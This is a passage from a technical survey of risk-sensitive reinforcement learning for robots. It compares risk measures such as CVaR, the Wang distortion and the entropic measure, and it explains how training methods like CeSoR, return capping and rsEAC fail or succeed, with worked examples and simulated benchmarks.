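The edge of the tail is itself a risk measure, called value at risk (VaR), and it ignores how bad the losses beyond that edge are. A's VaR at level 0.1 is 100, however bad the crash is. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares two plans. The first has a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second has a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. VaR at level 0.3 is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so minimising VaR means choosing the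 plan that could lose ten billion. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced VaR with CVaR in its rules on market risk. Limits on the probability of failure also ignore how bad a failure is, though Majumdar and Pavone consider them suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions.

### The Wang distortion

Like CVaR, the Wang distortion gives bad outcomes extra probability, but without a sharp cutoff at the edge of the tail. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and replaces τ, the probability of doing at most that well, with

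g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable and a positive η means risk aversion. The score is the average return under the new probabilities. At η = 0.75, the chance of A's crash rises from 0.1% to about 0.96%, and the chance of C's bad outcome from 50% to 77%. The scores are 89.4 for A, 90 for B and 78.1 for C.

The factor is larger for rarer outcomes and has no upper limit, whereas CVaR's cannot exceed 1/α. At η = 0.75, a one-in-a-million crash is weighted as if it were 31 times as likely, but that is still only 31 in a million. Schneider and colleagues trained ANYmal's controller with η between −1.5 and 1.5. At the most cautious setting in that range, A scores only 38.5, but a version of A that crashed once in a million episodes would score 99.4. The measure gives some weight to every outcome, but η is hard for a designer to interpret because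 it is neither a fraction of episodes nor a failure rate.

In the table, a lower score means less risk for variance and Gini deviation, while a higher score is better for the other measures. The last column gives the settings at which each measure, combined with the mean where necessary, makes A the best of the three policies.

| Measure | A | B | C | Settings that put A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
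| Mean | 98.9 | 90 | 100 | None |
| Variance | 1,209 | 0 | 1,600 | Penalty weight 0.0028 to 0.0074 |
| Gini deviation | 1.1 | 0 | 20 | Penalty weight 0.06 to 8.1 |
| Entropic, β = −0.01 | −311 | 90 | 92 | None |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 94.5 | 90 | 60 | α from 0.11 to 0.97 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 89 | 90 | 60 | As above |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | −10 | 90 | 60 | As above |
| Wang, η = 0.75 | 89.4 | 90 | 78.1 | η from 0.04 to 0.73 |

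In this example, moderate caution leads to the policy that crashes under four of the five risk measures. At mild settings, these measures already penalise C's frequent, harmless variation but give the rare crash too little weight. The entropic measure avoids this problem because its weight on a loss grows exponentially with the size of the loss.

### What the coherence axioms rule out

Mathematicians in finance approached the choice by listing properties that any sensible risk measure should have. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four and called the measures that satisfy them coherent. Majumdar and Pavone applied the idea to robotics and added two more. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a deposit before a robot may operate, large enough to cover the harm it might do. Costs are measured in money, and the risk measure is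 the size of the deposit. The first four properties below are those of Artzner and colleagues.

- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of $100 raises the deposit by $100.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.
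- Comonotone additivity: if the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, there is no discount for running both.
- Law invariance: only the distribution of costs matters, so two tasks with the same distribution need the same deposit.

Monotonicity is the hardest property to argue with, and mean-variance violates it. Compare B, which returns 90 for certain, with a policy D that returns 90 or 190 at even odds. D is never worse than B. Its mean is 140 and its variance is 2,500, so with a penalty weight of 0.03 it scores 140 − 75 = 65, below B's 90, because the penalty counts the possible bonus as risk. A weight of 0.03 is heavy, but the same error occurs at 0.0074, the smallest weight that ranks B above A, if the bonus is 300 points instead of 100. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example with two robot controllers, in which mean-variance selects the one whose cost is as high or higher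 under every disturbance.

Subtracting the Gini deviation preserves monotonicity as long as its weight is at most 1. Rejecting A requires a weight of 8.1, which is far above that limit and would give D a score of −62. CVaR, the Wang distortion and the entropic measure never give a policy a lower score because its outcomes are better.

Mean-variance satisfies law invariance and translation invariance, although Majumdar and Pavone list only the first. It is translation invariant because a fixed extra cost raises the mean by the same amount and leaves the variance unchanged. The entropic measure satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and law invariance. CVaR satisfies all six axioms, and a theorem from finance shows that every other measure that does so is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The Wang distortion belongs to this family, known as distortion risk measures, and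 Schneider and colleagues cite Majumdar and Pavone's argument as their reason for using it on ANYmal.

A robot designer may not need the other axioms. Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity on the ground that scaling all costs is only a change of units. But the losses themselves can also grow. A company that can absorb the loss of one robot may go bankrupt if a software fault breaks a thousand on the same day, so it is reasonable for the deposit to grow faster than the loss. The entropic measure, which violates this axiom, behaves this way. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity apply to low-level control. A humanoid robot may incur one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target, but it can't do the two separately, so it has nothing to diversify.

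The axioms also do little to determine how much weight a measure gives to catastrophes. They rule out certain absurd choices, but the designer still has to decide how cautious to be. The plain average satisfies all six axioms, and so does the worst case. CVaR at 0.2 is coherent and still ranks A above B, while the entropic measure at −0.01 is incoherent and ranks A last.

A risk measure should also lead to consistent decisions over time, and CVaR can fail to do so. Suppose a designer accepts a plan only if its CVaR at α = 2/3 is at least 0. After one step, the robot will be in one of two equally likely situations. The possible returns are −20, 20 and 20 in the first and −10, 10 and 10 in the second, and the three returns in each situation are equally likely. In either situation, the worst two returns average 0, so the designer would accept the plan after the step. Before the step, the worst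 four of the six returns are −20, −10, 10 and 10, which average −2.5, so the designer rejects the plan.

Majumdar and Pavone recommend avoiding such reversals by applying the risk measure at every step, to that step's reward plus the risk of what follows. They concede that the result is hard to interpret, and it can also be much more cautious than it looks. CVaR at 0.1 applied once to the whole return treats a bad trajectory as at most ten times as likely as it really is, but applied at each of three steps it can treat one as a thousand times as likely. The entropic measure of the whole return already breaks down into consistent steps, which is one reason control engineers have long favoured it.

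### Rescaling the rewards

Designers often multiply all rewards by a positive constant c to keep training stable. This doesn't change the risk-neutral optimum, but Luo and colleagues warn that it can change the mean-variance optimum, because it multiplies the mean by c and the variance by c².

With a variance penalty weight of 0.01, policy A scores 86.8, B 90 and C 84, so B is best. Dividing every reward by ten changes the means to 9.89, 9 and 10, the variances to about 12.1, 0 and 16, and the scores to 9.77, 9 and 9.84. B is now worst, although the robot's behaviour under each policy hasn't changed. CVaR at 0.1 goes from 89, 90 and 60 to 8.9, 9 and 6, so B stays first. The rescaling doesn't change the ranking under the Wang distortion either.

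Like variance, the entropic measure is sensitive to the scale of the rewards. In a small planning example from *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026), an agent on a grid commits to one of six destinations. With ordinary discounting, a risk-neutral agent chooses a gamble between 70 and 0. When the risk parameter β is −0.5, the best choice is a gamble between 40 and 10, and at β = −1.5 it is a certain 20. Tripling every reward at β = −0.5 has the same effect on the ranking as changing β to −1.5, so the agent would switch from the gamble to the certain reward.

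If rewards shrink by a factor of ten, β or the variance weight must grow by the same factor to keep the same level of risk aversion. A β or variance weight copied from another project is therefore meaningless without that project's reward scale.

### Matching the level to the failure rate

CVaR's level carries over between reward scales, but not between failure rates. Suppose a policy has a steady return except for failures, which occur with probability p and lower the return by L. As long as α is at least p,

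CVaR_α = ordinary return − L × p/α

For this kind of policy, CVaR at α = 0.1 has the same effect as making the loss from a crash ten times larger and maximising the average. α = 0.2 multiplies the loss by five, which, at one failure per 1,000 episodes, isn't enough to outweigh A's ten-point advantage over B.

α can be too small. Once it is below the failure rate, the tail contains only failures, and CVaR no longer depends on how often they happen. At α = 0.0005, a policy that crashes once in 1,000 episodes and one that crashes once in ten both score −1,000, although the first crashes a hundred times less often. The best decision can also depend on α. In an example from Smith and Chapman with a single control input, the input that was best at one level was not the best at any other.

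A designer who can state a tolerable failure rate and a cost can work out the level instead of guessing it:

1. Define the failure and convert the tolerable rate to a probability per episode, p. The driving example of Knox and colleagues allowed one crash per 500,000 km, which is about one in 50,000 trips of 10 km.
2. Write down L, the return lost in a failure, and D, the ordinary return worth giving up to avoid failures at that rate. For A and B, L is 1,100 and D is 10.
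3. Check what else makes returns vary. If most of the variation is harmless, as in C, rule out variance and Gini deviation. If harmless bad luck would also fill the worst episodes, record failures as a separate cost and apply CVaR to that, because CVaR of the return would reject C as well as A.
4. Set α = p × L/D. At this level, a policy that fails at exactly the tolerable rate scores the same as the safe alternative. For A and B the result is 0.001 × 1,100/10 = 0.11, the boundary in the table. A tolerance of one crash in 10,000 gives 0.011. For the car, where a successful trip is worth 1 and staying parked 0, a crash loss of 1,000 gives 0.02.
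5. Look at extreme results. If α comes out above 1, the crash price is already so high that the plain average is stricter than the stated tolerance. If α comes out below p, the loss from a crash is smaller than the gain from risking it, and no level of CVaR will help until the designer raises the price.
6. Count the episodes that will fall in the tail. At α = 0.011, a batch of 10,000 episodes has 110 of them, of which about one is a crash at the tolerable rate. If that is too few to learn from, the designer can make L and α larger by the same factor, which leaves the boundary where it was. This doesn't make crashes any more frequent in the data, which is a problem for the training method.
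7. Score a handful of invented policies before training anything. They should include one that varies harmlessly, one that is never worse than another and one that always fails. Then multiply all rewards by ten and see whether the order changes.

Readers who prefer the Wang distortion or the entropic measure can replace step 4 with a numerical search for the setting at which the two policies tie. For A and B, that is η ≈ 0.73 for the Wang distortion or β ≈ −0.0032 for the entropic measure. For applications where nobody can state a rate or a price, Majumdar and Pavone suggest inferring a risk measure from the choices people make in the same situation. That would reproduce human caution, including any mistakes people make about events they have never seen.

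## Training a policy on its worst outcomes

A risk measure scores a distribution of returns, but a training algorithm has only batches of episodes from which to estimate which policy changes would improve the score. Every episode carries some information about the average return, but most carry none about CVaR, and under the entropic measure one bad episode can outweigh all the others in its batch. The main training methods handle this differently, and each tends to fail in a way that an engineer can recognise in the training logs.

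### Predicting the whole distribution

An ordinary critic learns from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A distributional critic uses the same equation with whole distributions in place of averages:

Z(s, a) = R + γ × Z(S′, A′), in distribution

Here Z(s, a) is the return after taking action a in state s, R is the next reward, S′ and A′ are the next state and action, and γ is the discount factor, usually slightly below 1. "In distribution" means that both sides of the equation have the same probability distribution, though their values may differ on a single run.

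Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* why learning from this equation works for a fixed policy. If error is measured as the gap between matching quantiles of the predicted and true distributions, each application of the right-hand side multiplies the critic's largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, 69 applications at least halve the error. The guarantee doesn't extend to a policy that keeps switching to whichever action currently looks best on average. With such a policy, the predicted distributions may never settle.

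Most distributional critics represent the distribution as a list of quantiles. Millard, Alm and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization*, use a typical procedure:

1. The critic outputs K numbers. Output k estimates the quantile at level (k − ½)/K, so with K = 10 the lowest output estimates the 5% quantile.
2. After each step, the algorithm takes the critic's quantiles for the next state, multiplies them by γ and adds the reward just received. With a reward of 2, γ = 0.9 and next-state quantiles of −50, 10, 20 and 30, the targets are −43, 11, 20 and 29.
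3. The algorithm compares every output with every target, using a lopsided loss. For the 5% quantile, a target below the output counts 19 times as much as one equally far above it, so the output settles where about 5% of targets lie below it.
4. The average of the lowest αK outputs estimates the CVaR.
5. The actor makes an action more likely if it does better than expected on a weighted sum of the mean and the CVaR.

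A short list of quantiles can miss rare failures. With 32 outputs, the lowest one estimates the 1.6% quantile, so the critic would miss the crashes of Policy A, the delivery robot that crashes once in 1,000 episodes. All 32 outputs would be 100, and the estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 would also be 100, although the true value is 89. The critic would need 500 outputs for the lowest one to reach the 0.1% level. IQN takes the quantile level as an input instead of using a fixed list, but if training draws levels uniformly, only one in 1,000 on average falls in the range that includes the crash.

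To check for this, an engineer can log how often the actual return falls below each predicted quantile. About 5% of returns should fall below the predicted 5% quantile. If the robot keeps falling over while the lowest predicted quantiles stay close to its ordinary return, the critic has not learned the tail of the return distribution.

Quantiles can also be out of order, with the 5% output above the 10% output, because nothing in the loss forces them to increase. The average of the lowest outputs is then no longer the CVaR. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) fix this in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* by sorting the outputs before using them. Sorting also helps newer critics that generate returns by moving random starting values along a learned path. Standard training pairs starting values with target returns at random, so the same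 starting value may be paired with a low return in one update and a high one in the next. Groom and colleagues sort both sets and pair them by rank, which helps their critic recover distributions with several peaks more accurately.

When robots in different buildings train separate critics and a server averages the network weights, the averaging can also blur peaks in the predicted distribution together and shrink its tail. To prevent this, Millard and colleagues keep each robot's critic close to a reference built from its own recent predictions, giving extra weight to predictions with a bad tail. In simulated tasks, including highway driving, this lowered the rate of accidents or other catastrophes compared with critics that predict only the mean. A sudden rise in the lowest quantiles just after the server sends out the averaged critic is a sign that averaging has shrunk the tail.

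### Learning only from the worst episodes

CVaR policy gradient needs no critic. It runs N episodes, keeps the worst αN and adjusts the policy in the direction

(1/αN) × Σᵢ (Rᵢ − q) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The outer sum covers only the worst αN episodes, Rᵢ is the return of episode i, and q is the return at the edge of the tail. The last term is the change in the network's weights that would make the actions in that episode more likely. Rᵢ − q is never positive, so the update makes every action in a bad episode less likely, in proportion to how far the episode's return falls below q.

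At α = 0.05, the algorithm throws away 95% of its experience. Rare failures make this worse. A failure that happens once in 1,000 episodes appears in a batch of 30 with probability

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.03

so about 97% of batches contain no example of it. For policy A at α = 0.1, all 30 returns in such a batch are 100, every Rᵢ − q is zero, and the policy doesn't change. About one batch in 34 contains a crash. Its worst three episodes return −1,000, 100 and 100, and the whole update comes from the crash. If that episode lasted 1,000 steps, all 1,000 actions get the same blame, including the many that had nothing to do with the crash. In the logs, the batch CVaR stays at 100 for long stretches and occasionally drops to −267. Its long-run average is the correct 89, but no single batch gives a figure near that.

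The method can also stop learning even when bad episodes are common. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path takes an average of 32 points. The long path avoids the guard and is best for CVaR at α = 0.05. During training, the standard method took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but those episodes never ranked among the worst 5%. In most updates, the worst episodes all reached neither the guard nor the target and returned exactly −32. Because their returns were identical, the gradient was zero.

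They also prove that waiting doesn't help. If a share β of episodes has the same lowest return, and β is larger than α, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25, batches of 400 and a million updates, the bound on the chance of escape is about one in 80 million. A larger batch lowers the bound further, because training can escape only if a batch happens to contain unusually few of the worst episodes. An engineer can spot the problem when the gradient is close to zero and the batch CVaR equals the lowest return in the batch.

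### CeSoR: an easier start and harder conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' own method, CeSoR, combines two changes. The first is a schedule that starts with the plain average and tightens α gradually. At update m out of M, the algorithm uses the level

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) × m/(0.8M))

Training in the maze lasted 250 updates, so the level was about 0.5 after 100 updates and reached 0.05 after 200. Early in training, the policy can therefore learn from episodes that reach the target.

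The second change makes difficult conditions more common. A sampler finds the conditions that produced the worst fifth of returns and shifts the simulator towards them, for instance by making the guard appear more often. One episode in five still uses the original conditions, in case the dangerous ones change as the policy improves. Each altered episode is weighted by its original probability divided by its new probability, so that the policy isn't trained as if the dangerous conditions were normal.

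The sampler is the more useful of the two for rare failures. If it raises the frequency of a one-in-1,000 condition to one in 20, a batch of 30 has a 79% chance of including that condition, up from 3%. Greenberg and colleagues limit the weights that correct for this oversampling to between 1/5 and 5 for stability, which makes the trained policy more cautious than the stated α implies. A condition sampled 100 times as often as it really occurs should get a weight of 0.01 but gets 0.2, so it counts 20 times as much as it should.

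In the maze, CeSoR learned the long path. Training with the sampler alone still ignored successful episodes. The schedule alone led to the short path, because a policy that starts out risk-neutral settles on that path before α becomes small.

A driving test comes closer to a physical failure than a test with noisy rewards because it includes collisions, although the car and its dangers are simple. The agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds and tries to stay close without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car has a 0.2% chance of braking hard, so about 4% of episodes include hard braking. At α = 0.01, CeSoR cut the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines. It kept a larger distance and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral policy had. Standard CVaR policy gradient did worse on its own objective than the risk-neutral policy did.

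CeSoR requires control over the training conditions. A simulator provides this control, but the designer has to know which conditions to vary. For example, a sampler that changes only how often the lead car brakes will not expose the policy to icy roads.

### Mixture policies and return capping

Luo and colleagues' mixture policy needs no such control. It combines an ordinary risk-neutral policy πⁿ with an adjustable policy π′:

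π(a | s) = w(s) × π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) × πⁿ(a | s)

The weight w(s) depends on the state, so the robot can be cautious near a hazard and behave normally elsewhere. CVaR policy gradient trains π′ and w, while the risk-neutral part, πⁿ, learns from all the stored episodes, including those that the CVaR update discards. The standard method stops learning when its worst episodes all have the same return. Here, πⁿ already reaches the goal some of the time, so the returns of the worst episodes differ.

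Luo and colleagues tested this in a version of the maze with a noisy cell on the short path. Standard CVaR policy gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. The mixture learned the long path and relied on its adjustable part mainly near the start, where the two paths separate. In a simulated lunar landing, touching down on the right half of the ground added a random bonus or penalty. The mixture landed on the left more often while earning about as much reward as a risk-neutral policy. The right half was no more dangerous than the left, so this result is about avoiding variable rewards, not crashes.

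The approach suits a robot that needs caution in only a few places. A legged robot that should lower its body and shorten its steps everywhere would benefit little from a risk-neutral gait. Logging the average of w is useful because a value near zero means the policy has become almost entirely risk-neutral.

In *Return Capping* (2025), Mead, Costen and colleagues keep every episode but replace its return R with min(R, C), where C is a cap. An episode that returns more than C earns no extra credit, but the policy can still learn from it. They prove that a policy with the best average capped return also has the best CVaR if C equals the return at the edge of the optimal policy's tail. This follows from the CVaR formula with a maximum over s, because maximising the average of min(R, C) also minimises the average shortfall below C.

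With the delivery robots at α = 0.1, the slow policy B has the best CVaR and always returns 90, so the correct cap is 90. With that cap, the average returns are 88.9 for A (the policy that crashes), 90 for B and 75 for C (the policy with harmless delays), so B scores highest. With a cap of 100, the averages are 98.9, 90 and 80, and A scores highest. Nobody knows the correct cap in advance, so the algorithm moves the cap towards the tail edge of the policy it is currently training. If that policy is A, the edge is 100, and training could stay with A. Standard CVaR policy gradient can also get stuck at A, because a small shift from A towards B lowers the CVaR.

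The cap also needs a minimum. If the cap falls to the lowest return in the batch, all capped returns become equal and the gradient vanishes again. Mead and colleagues set the minimum slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing, such as one that keeps a robot parked. If the cap stays at this minimum for most of a run, that suggests the policy has not yet learned anything better than doing nothing.

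Mead and colleagues use a betting game to show why starting from a risk-neutral policy can backfire. A player with 16 tokens makes six bets and wins each with a probability of 80%. Betting everything each time has the highest average, about 268 tokens, but 74% of games end with nothing. The worst 20% of games therefore all have the same result, and an algorithm that learns this policy before lowering α to 0.2 has no gradient to follow. Mead and colleagues report better CVaR with capping than with the baselines in this game, in mazes and in a road-navigation task, all tests where the losses are tokens, payments or travel time.

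### Exponentials that overflow or vanish

The entropic measure uses every episode, but it is hard to learn from single steps. A robot experiences only one next state at a time, and for a single state with value V, (1/β) log exp(βV) is just V. An algorithm that averaged such samples would learn the ordinary mean, with no risk aversion at all. The averaging has to happen before the logarithm, so algorithms learn the exponential of the value, written here as E(s, a). It obeys the exponential Bellman equation:

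E(s, a) = exp(βR) × average of E(S′, A′)

Rewards now multiply along the episode instead of adding up, which soon produces extreme numbers. A standard 32-bit number overflows above about e⁸⁸ and rounds to zero below about e⁻¹⁰³. At β = −1, a return of 200 becomes zero and a return of −200 overflows. Granados and Pacheco show that in a task of balancing a pole on a cart, where returns are positive, the values and gradients almost vanished with negative β and were orders of magnitude too large with positive β. A network that predicted the exponential directly learned the best policy at only one of four settings of β. In a small grid world with a cliff, the values at β = −10 were so extreme that the agent never reached its destination.

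Their algorithm, rsEAC, avoids storing the exponential:

1. The critic outputs x, the logarithm of the exponential value. Dividing x by β gives the risk-adjusted return.
2. For each recorded step, the target is y = βr + γx′, where r is the reward and x′ is the output for the next state. With two critics available, a risk-averse agent uses the more pessimistic x′.
3. The gradient of the squared error contains the factor eˣ(eˣ − eʸ). The algorithm rewrites it as eᵐ × f, where m = x + max(x, y) and f always lies between −1 and 1, so only eᵐ can become extreme.
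4. For negative β, the algorithm subtracts the smallest m in the batch from all the others. This rescales the gradients but keeps their proportions.
5. It then clips the result at 5, so no step can have more than e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of another.
6. The actor changes its action in the direction that raises x/β.

With these changes, the critic learned the best policy for the cart at all four settings. The full algorithm also trained simulated robots to avoid regions with noisy rewards.

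Clipping weakens the feature that makes the entropic measure attractive for catastrophes. Take policy A at β = −0.01, a setting that Granados and Pacheco tried, and treat each trip as a single step. Ordinary trips have a target of −1 and a weight of 1. The crash has a target of 10 and would have an enormous weight, but the clip reduces it to 148. The critic's output then settles where the two pulls balance:

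0.999 × (1 − e^(−1−x)) ≈ 0.001 × 148

The solution is x ≈ −0.84, which gives a score of about 84, whereas the exact entropic score is −311. The 84 is still slightly below B's 90, but a crash penalty ten times as large would give the same score. A real task has many steps and a wider range of values in each batch, so the size of the effect will differ. The share of steps that reach the clip is worth logging, because a high share means the critic no longer distinguishes bad outcomes from disastrous ones.

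The signs of numerical trouble are value estimates stuck at zero or infinity and gradients that differ by many orders of magnitude between batches. A simple test is to use a task with no randomness, where x/β should be close to an ordinary critic's estimate. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their safeguards may not stabilise training in every setting and that β needs tuning for each task.

### Penalising variance by changing the reward

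Mean-variance policy iteration, which Zhang, Liu and Whiteson published in 2021, leaves the learning algorithm alone and alters the reward. It penalises the variance of the reward at each step, E[r²] − (E[r])². The squared average is awkward because it depends on everything the policy does, but it equals the maximum over μ of 2μE[r] − μ². Once μ is fixed, each step can have its own altered reward:

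altered reward = r − λr² + 2λμr

The algorithm measures the average reward per step under the current policy, uses it as μ, trains a risk-neutral agent on the altered reward, and repeats. Its main advantage is that any standard method can do the training.

The squared term causes trouble with large positive rewards. Luo and colleagues show this in the maze from their Gini deviation paper, with the goal reward set to 20. An untrained agent wanders at −1 per step until the 100-step limit, which gives μ ≈ −0.095. At λ = 0.1, the altered goal reward is

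20 − 0.1 × 400 + 2 × 0.1 × (−0.095) × 20 ≈ −20.4

so reaching the goal has become a punishment, although it carries no risk. With μ near zero, this happens to any reward above 1/λ, which is 10 here.

An agent can still learn to reach the goal when the altered goal reward is negative. In the experiment with λ = 0.2, the goal reward fell to about −61, but the agent still found the safe path because reaching the goal ended the episode with a total of about −70, compared with −95 for wandering until time ran out. When the original goal reward was 40, the altered reward was about −282, and the agent got a higher altered return by never reaching the goal. In the logs, this problem typically appears as episodes that run to the time limit while the altered return keeps improving. An engineer can also check for it before training by applying the formula to the largest rewards.

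The squared term greatly increases a large penalty. At λ = 0.1, a crash reward of −1,000 becomes about −101,000, roughly 100 times the original penalty. The method can therefore discourage crashes when the crash penalty is the only large reward in the task. A designer could get the same effect by raising the crash penalty directly, without also penalising the robot for arriving.

### When the best action depends on past rewards

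The example with six possible returns showed that a designer who uses CVaR can reject a plan at the start and accept it one step later. This time inconsistency also complicates methods that choose actions one step at a time, because the best action for the whole episode can depend on the reward the robot has already collected, even when its physical state is the same.

Suppose a delivery robot makes a trip in two parts. The first part earns 0 or 40 points with equal probability, depending on whether a lift is busy. In the second part, the robot can take a corridor that always earns 20, or a shortcut that earns 50 points 80% of the time and ends in a collision that scores −30 the other 20%. The designer wants to maximize CVaR at α = 0.5, which is the average score over the worse half of all trips.

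An agent that looks only at the remaining return compares 20 for the corridor with (0.2 × (−30) + 0.3 × 50)/0.5 = 18 for the shortcut, so it always takes the corridor. The table shows how the four possible policies do over the whole trip.

| After a delay | After no delay | CVaR of the whole trip | Trips with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Corridor | 20 | 0% |
| Shortcut | Corridor | 34 | 10% |
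| Shortcut | Shortcut | 26 | 20% |
| Corridor | Shortcut | 18 | 10% |

The best policy for the whole trip takes the shortcut only when the robot is late. A delayed trip is already in the worse half, and CVaR is a plain average within that half, so the shortcut's mean of 34 beats the corridor's 20. The agent that chose step by step optimised a different objective and never collided, while the policy with the better CVaR collided on one trip in ten. Correcting the inconsistency therefore improves the stated objective, but the corrected robot may hit more people if the reward penalises collisions too lightly.

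The usual correction is to give the policy the reward so far as an extra input. Lim and Malik (2022), whose work Luo and colleagues describe in the mixture-policy paper, first proved by counterexample that choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step can lead to a policy that is optimal neither for the whole episode nor for a risk measure applied step by step. They then built on a result by Bäuerle and Ott (2011). The agent starts with a target return, subtracts each reward as it arrives, and chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall below what remains. (With discounting, it also divides the remainder by γ after each step.)

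In the example, the right target is 50. After a delay, the robot still needs 50 points to reach it, and the expected shortfall is 30 for the corridor and 0.2 × 80 = 16 for the shortcut. Without a delay, it needs 10 points, and the expected shortfall is 0 for the corridor and 0.2 × 40 = 8 for the shortcut. So the robot takes the shortcut when it is late and the corridor otherwise, which is the best policy in the table.

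This correction works once the agent has found the optimum, but Lim and Malik prove little about how the agent gets there. In Luo and colleagues' lunar landing test at α = 0.1, neither the corrected rule nor the uncorrected one learned a reasonable policy. Moghimi and colleagues prove a stronger result for tasks with a known, finite length. They add the running total to the state, work backwards from the last step to find the best policy for every possible starting total, then search for the starting total with the best score. This method covers CVaR and several other measures, but the agent has to learn good behaviour for many totals it will rarely reach.

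CVaR policy gradient and return capping score whole episodes, so they don't need to split the objective into steps. Their policies still need the running total as an input, because without it the robot cannot distinguish a late trip from a punctual one. Mead and colleagues include it for this reason.

In the 2015 paper that linked CVaR to an adversary who changes the odds, Chow and colleagues also proposed a way to plan without the running total, by adjusting the level α after each step. Hau, Delage and colleagues published counterexamples in 2023 showing that this method can fail when the planner has to choose actions. The link between CVaR and the adversary still holds for any given policy.

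An agent that optimizes the entropic measure does not need a running total of its rewards, because past rewards only multiply every option by the same factor. But when rewards are discounted, β should shrink in proportion to the discount to optimize the measure over the whole episode. At γ = 0.99, β should fall to 37% of its initial value after 100 steps. rsEAC keeps β constant, so late in an episode it is more cautious than the entropic measure of the discounted return requires.

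## Testing in simulated tasks with a noisy region

Testing whether a risk-averse training method makes a robot cautious requires a task with some risk to avoid. Standard robot simulations have little, because their physics and rewards contain almost no randomness. Researchers therefore often add random noise to the reward in one part of the simulated world and check whether the trained robot stays out of it.

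### How the test works

Noisy-region tests use four control tasks from the software library OpenAI Gym. The tasks run on MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how jointed bodies move under motors, gravity and contact. In Inverted Pendulum, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 point per step until the pole tilts more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Swimmer is a chain of three segments with two motors, HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with six motors, and Ant is a four-legged robot with eight. In these three tasks, the agent is rewarded mainly for moving fast.

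Luo and colleagues adapted three of the tasks in their 2023 paper on the Gini deviation:

1. They chose a threshold on the robot's X-position, its location along the track. At every step past the threshold, the simulator adds a random number to the reward, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. They added the X-position to the policy's inputs where it was missing, because the policy could not otherwise tell where the noise begins.
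3. They rewarded speed in both directions. The original tasks reward only movement to the right, so a robot would go right whatever the noise.
4. They measured the visiting rate, the share of an episode's steps that the robot spends in the noisy region.

For the pendulum, they also cut the range of random starting speeds to a twentieth of its usual size so that the cart would not roll into the noisy region by accident.

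Luo and colleagues credit the idea of defining a region by X-position to two papers on constraint learning, by Malik and colleagues (2021) and Liu and colleagues (2023). In constraint learning, an algorithm infers the unstated rules an expert follows from the expert's behavior, and a boundary like this one can mark ground that the robot must not enter. Here the robot may cross the boundary freely, and only its reward becomes less predictable.

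Later papers kept the design but changed the settings:

| Task | Luo and colleagues, 2023 | Luo and colleagues, 2024 | Granados and Pacheco, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | X > 0.01, σ = 10 | X > 0.04, σ = 10 | X > 0.01, σ = 1 |
| Swimmer | X > 0.5, σ = 10 | Not used | X > 0.5, σ = 10 |
| HalfCheetah | X < −3, σ = 10 | X < −3, σ = 50 | X < −3, σ = 10 |
| Ant | Not used | X < −3, σ = 50 | X > 0.5, σ = 7 |

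The noise is independent across steps, so after n noisy steps the total noise in the return has a standard deviation of σ√n. For 100 noisy steps, this is 100 points at σ = 10, which is as much as the pendulum earns in that time. It is 500 points at σ = 50 and 10 points at σ = 1.

### Mean-Gini and the variance methods

In their 2023 experiments, Luo and colleagues compared mean-Gini, which maximises the average return minus a multiple of the Gini deviation, with three older methods that penalise the variance of the return. They also included mean-variance policy iteration and ordinary risk-neutral training. They trained each method ten times, with different random seeds, and tested the policies for 20 episodes at each evaluation. Mean-Gini achieved higher returns than the three return-variance methods and visited the noisy region less often. Mean-variance policy iteration also learned to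 avoid the noisy region in all three tasks.

That second success shows that a method with a serious known fault can pass this test easily. The method's squared-reward penalty kept it from the goal in the maze, but does little harm here because the MuJoCo tasks have no large one-off reward, so the penalty falls mostly on the noise. At the setting used here, λ = 0.2, a noisy step with σ = 10 loses 0.2 × 100 = 20 points on average, while an ordinary step in the pendulum task earns 1.

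Luo and colleagues also built versions of HalfCheetah and Swimmer that reward only forward movement. Once the robot's position, X, is above zero, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 × (1 − X/20), so it shrinks as the robot moves forward. Only mean-Gini showed a clear tendency to move forward, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that it depends less on how the designer sets the rewards. But a robot that never passes X = 0 meets no noise, so the other methods may have held back because they were more cautious than mean-Gini, or because they learned badly.

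### Mixture policies and the trouble with wandering

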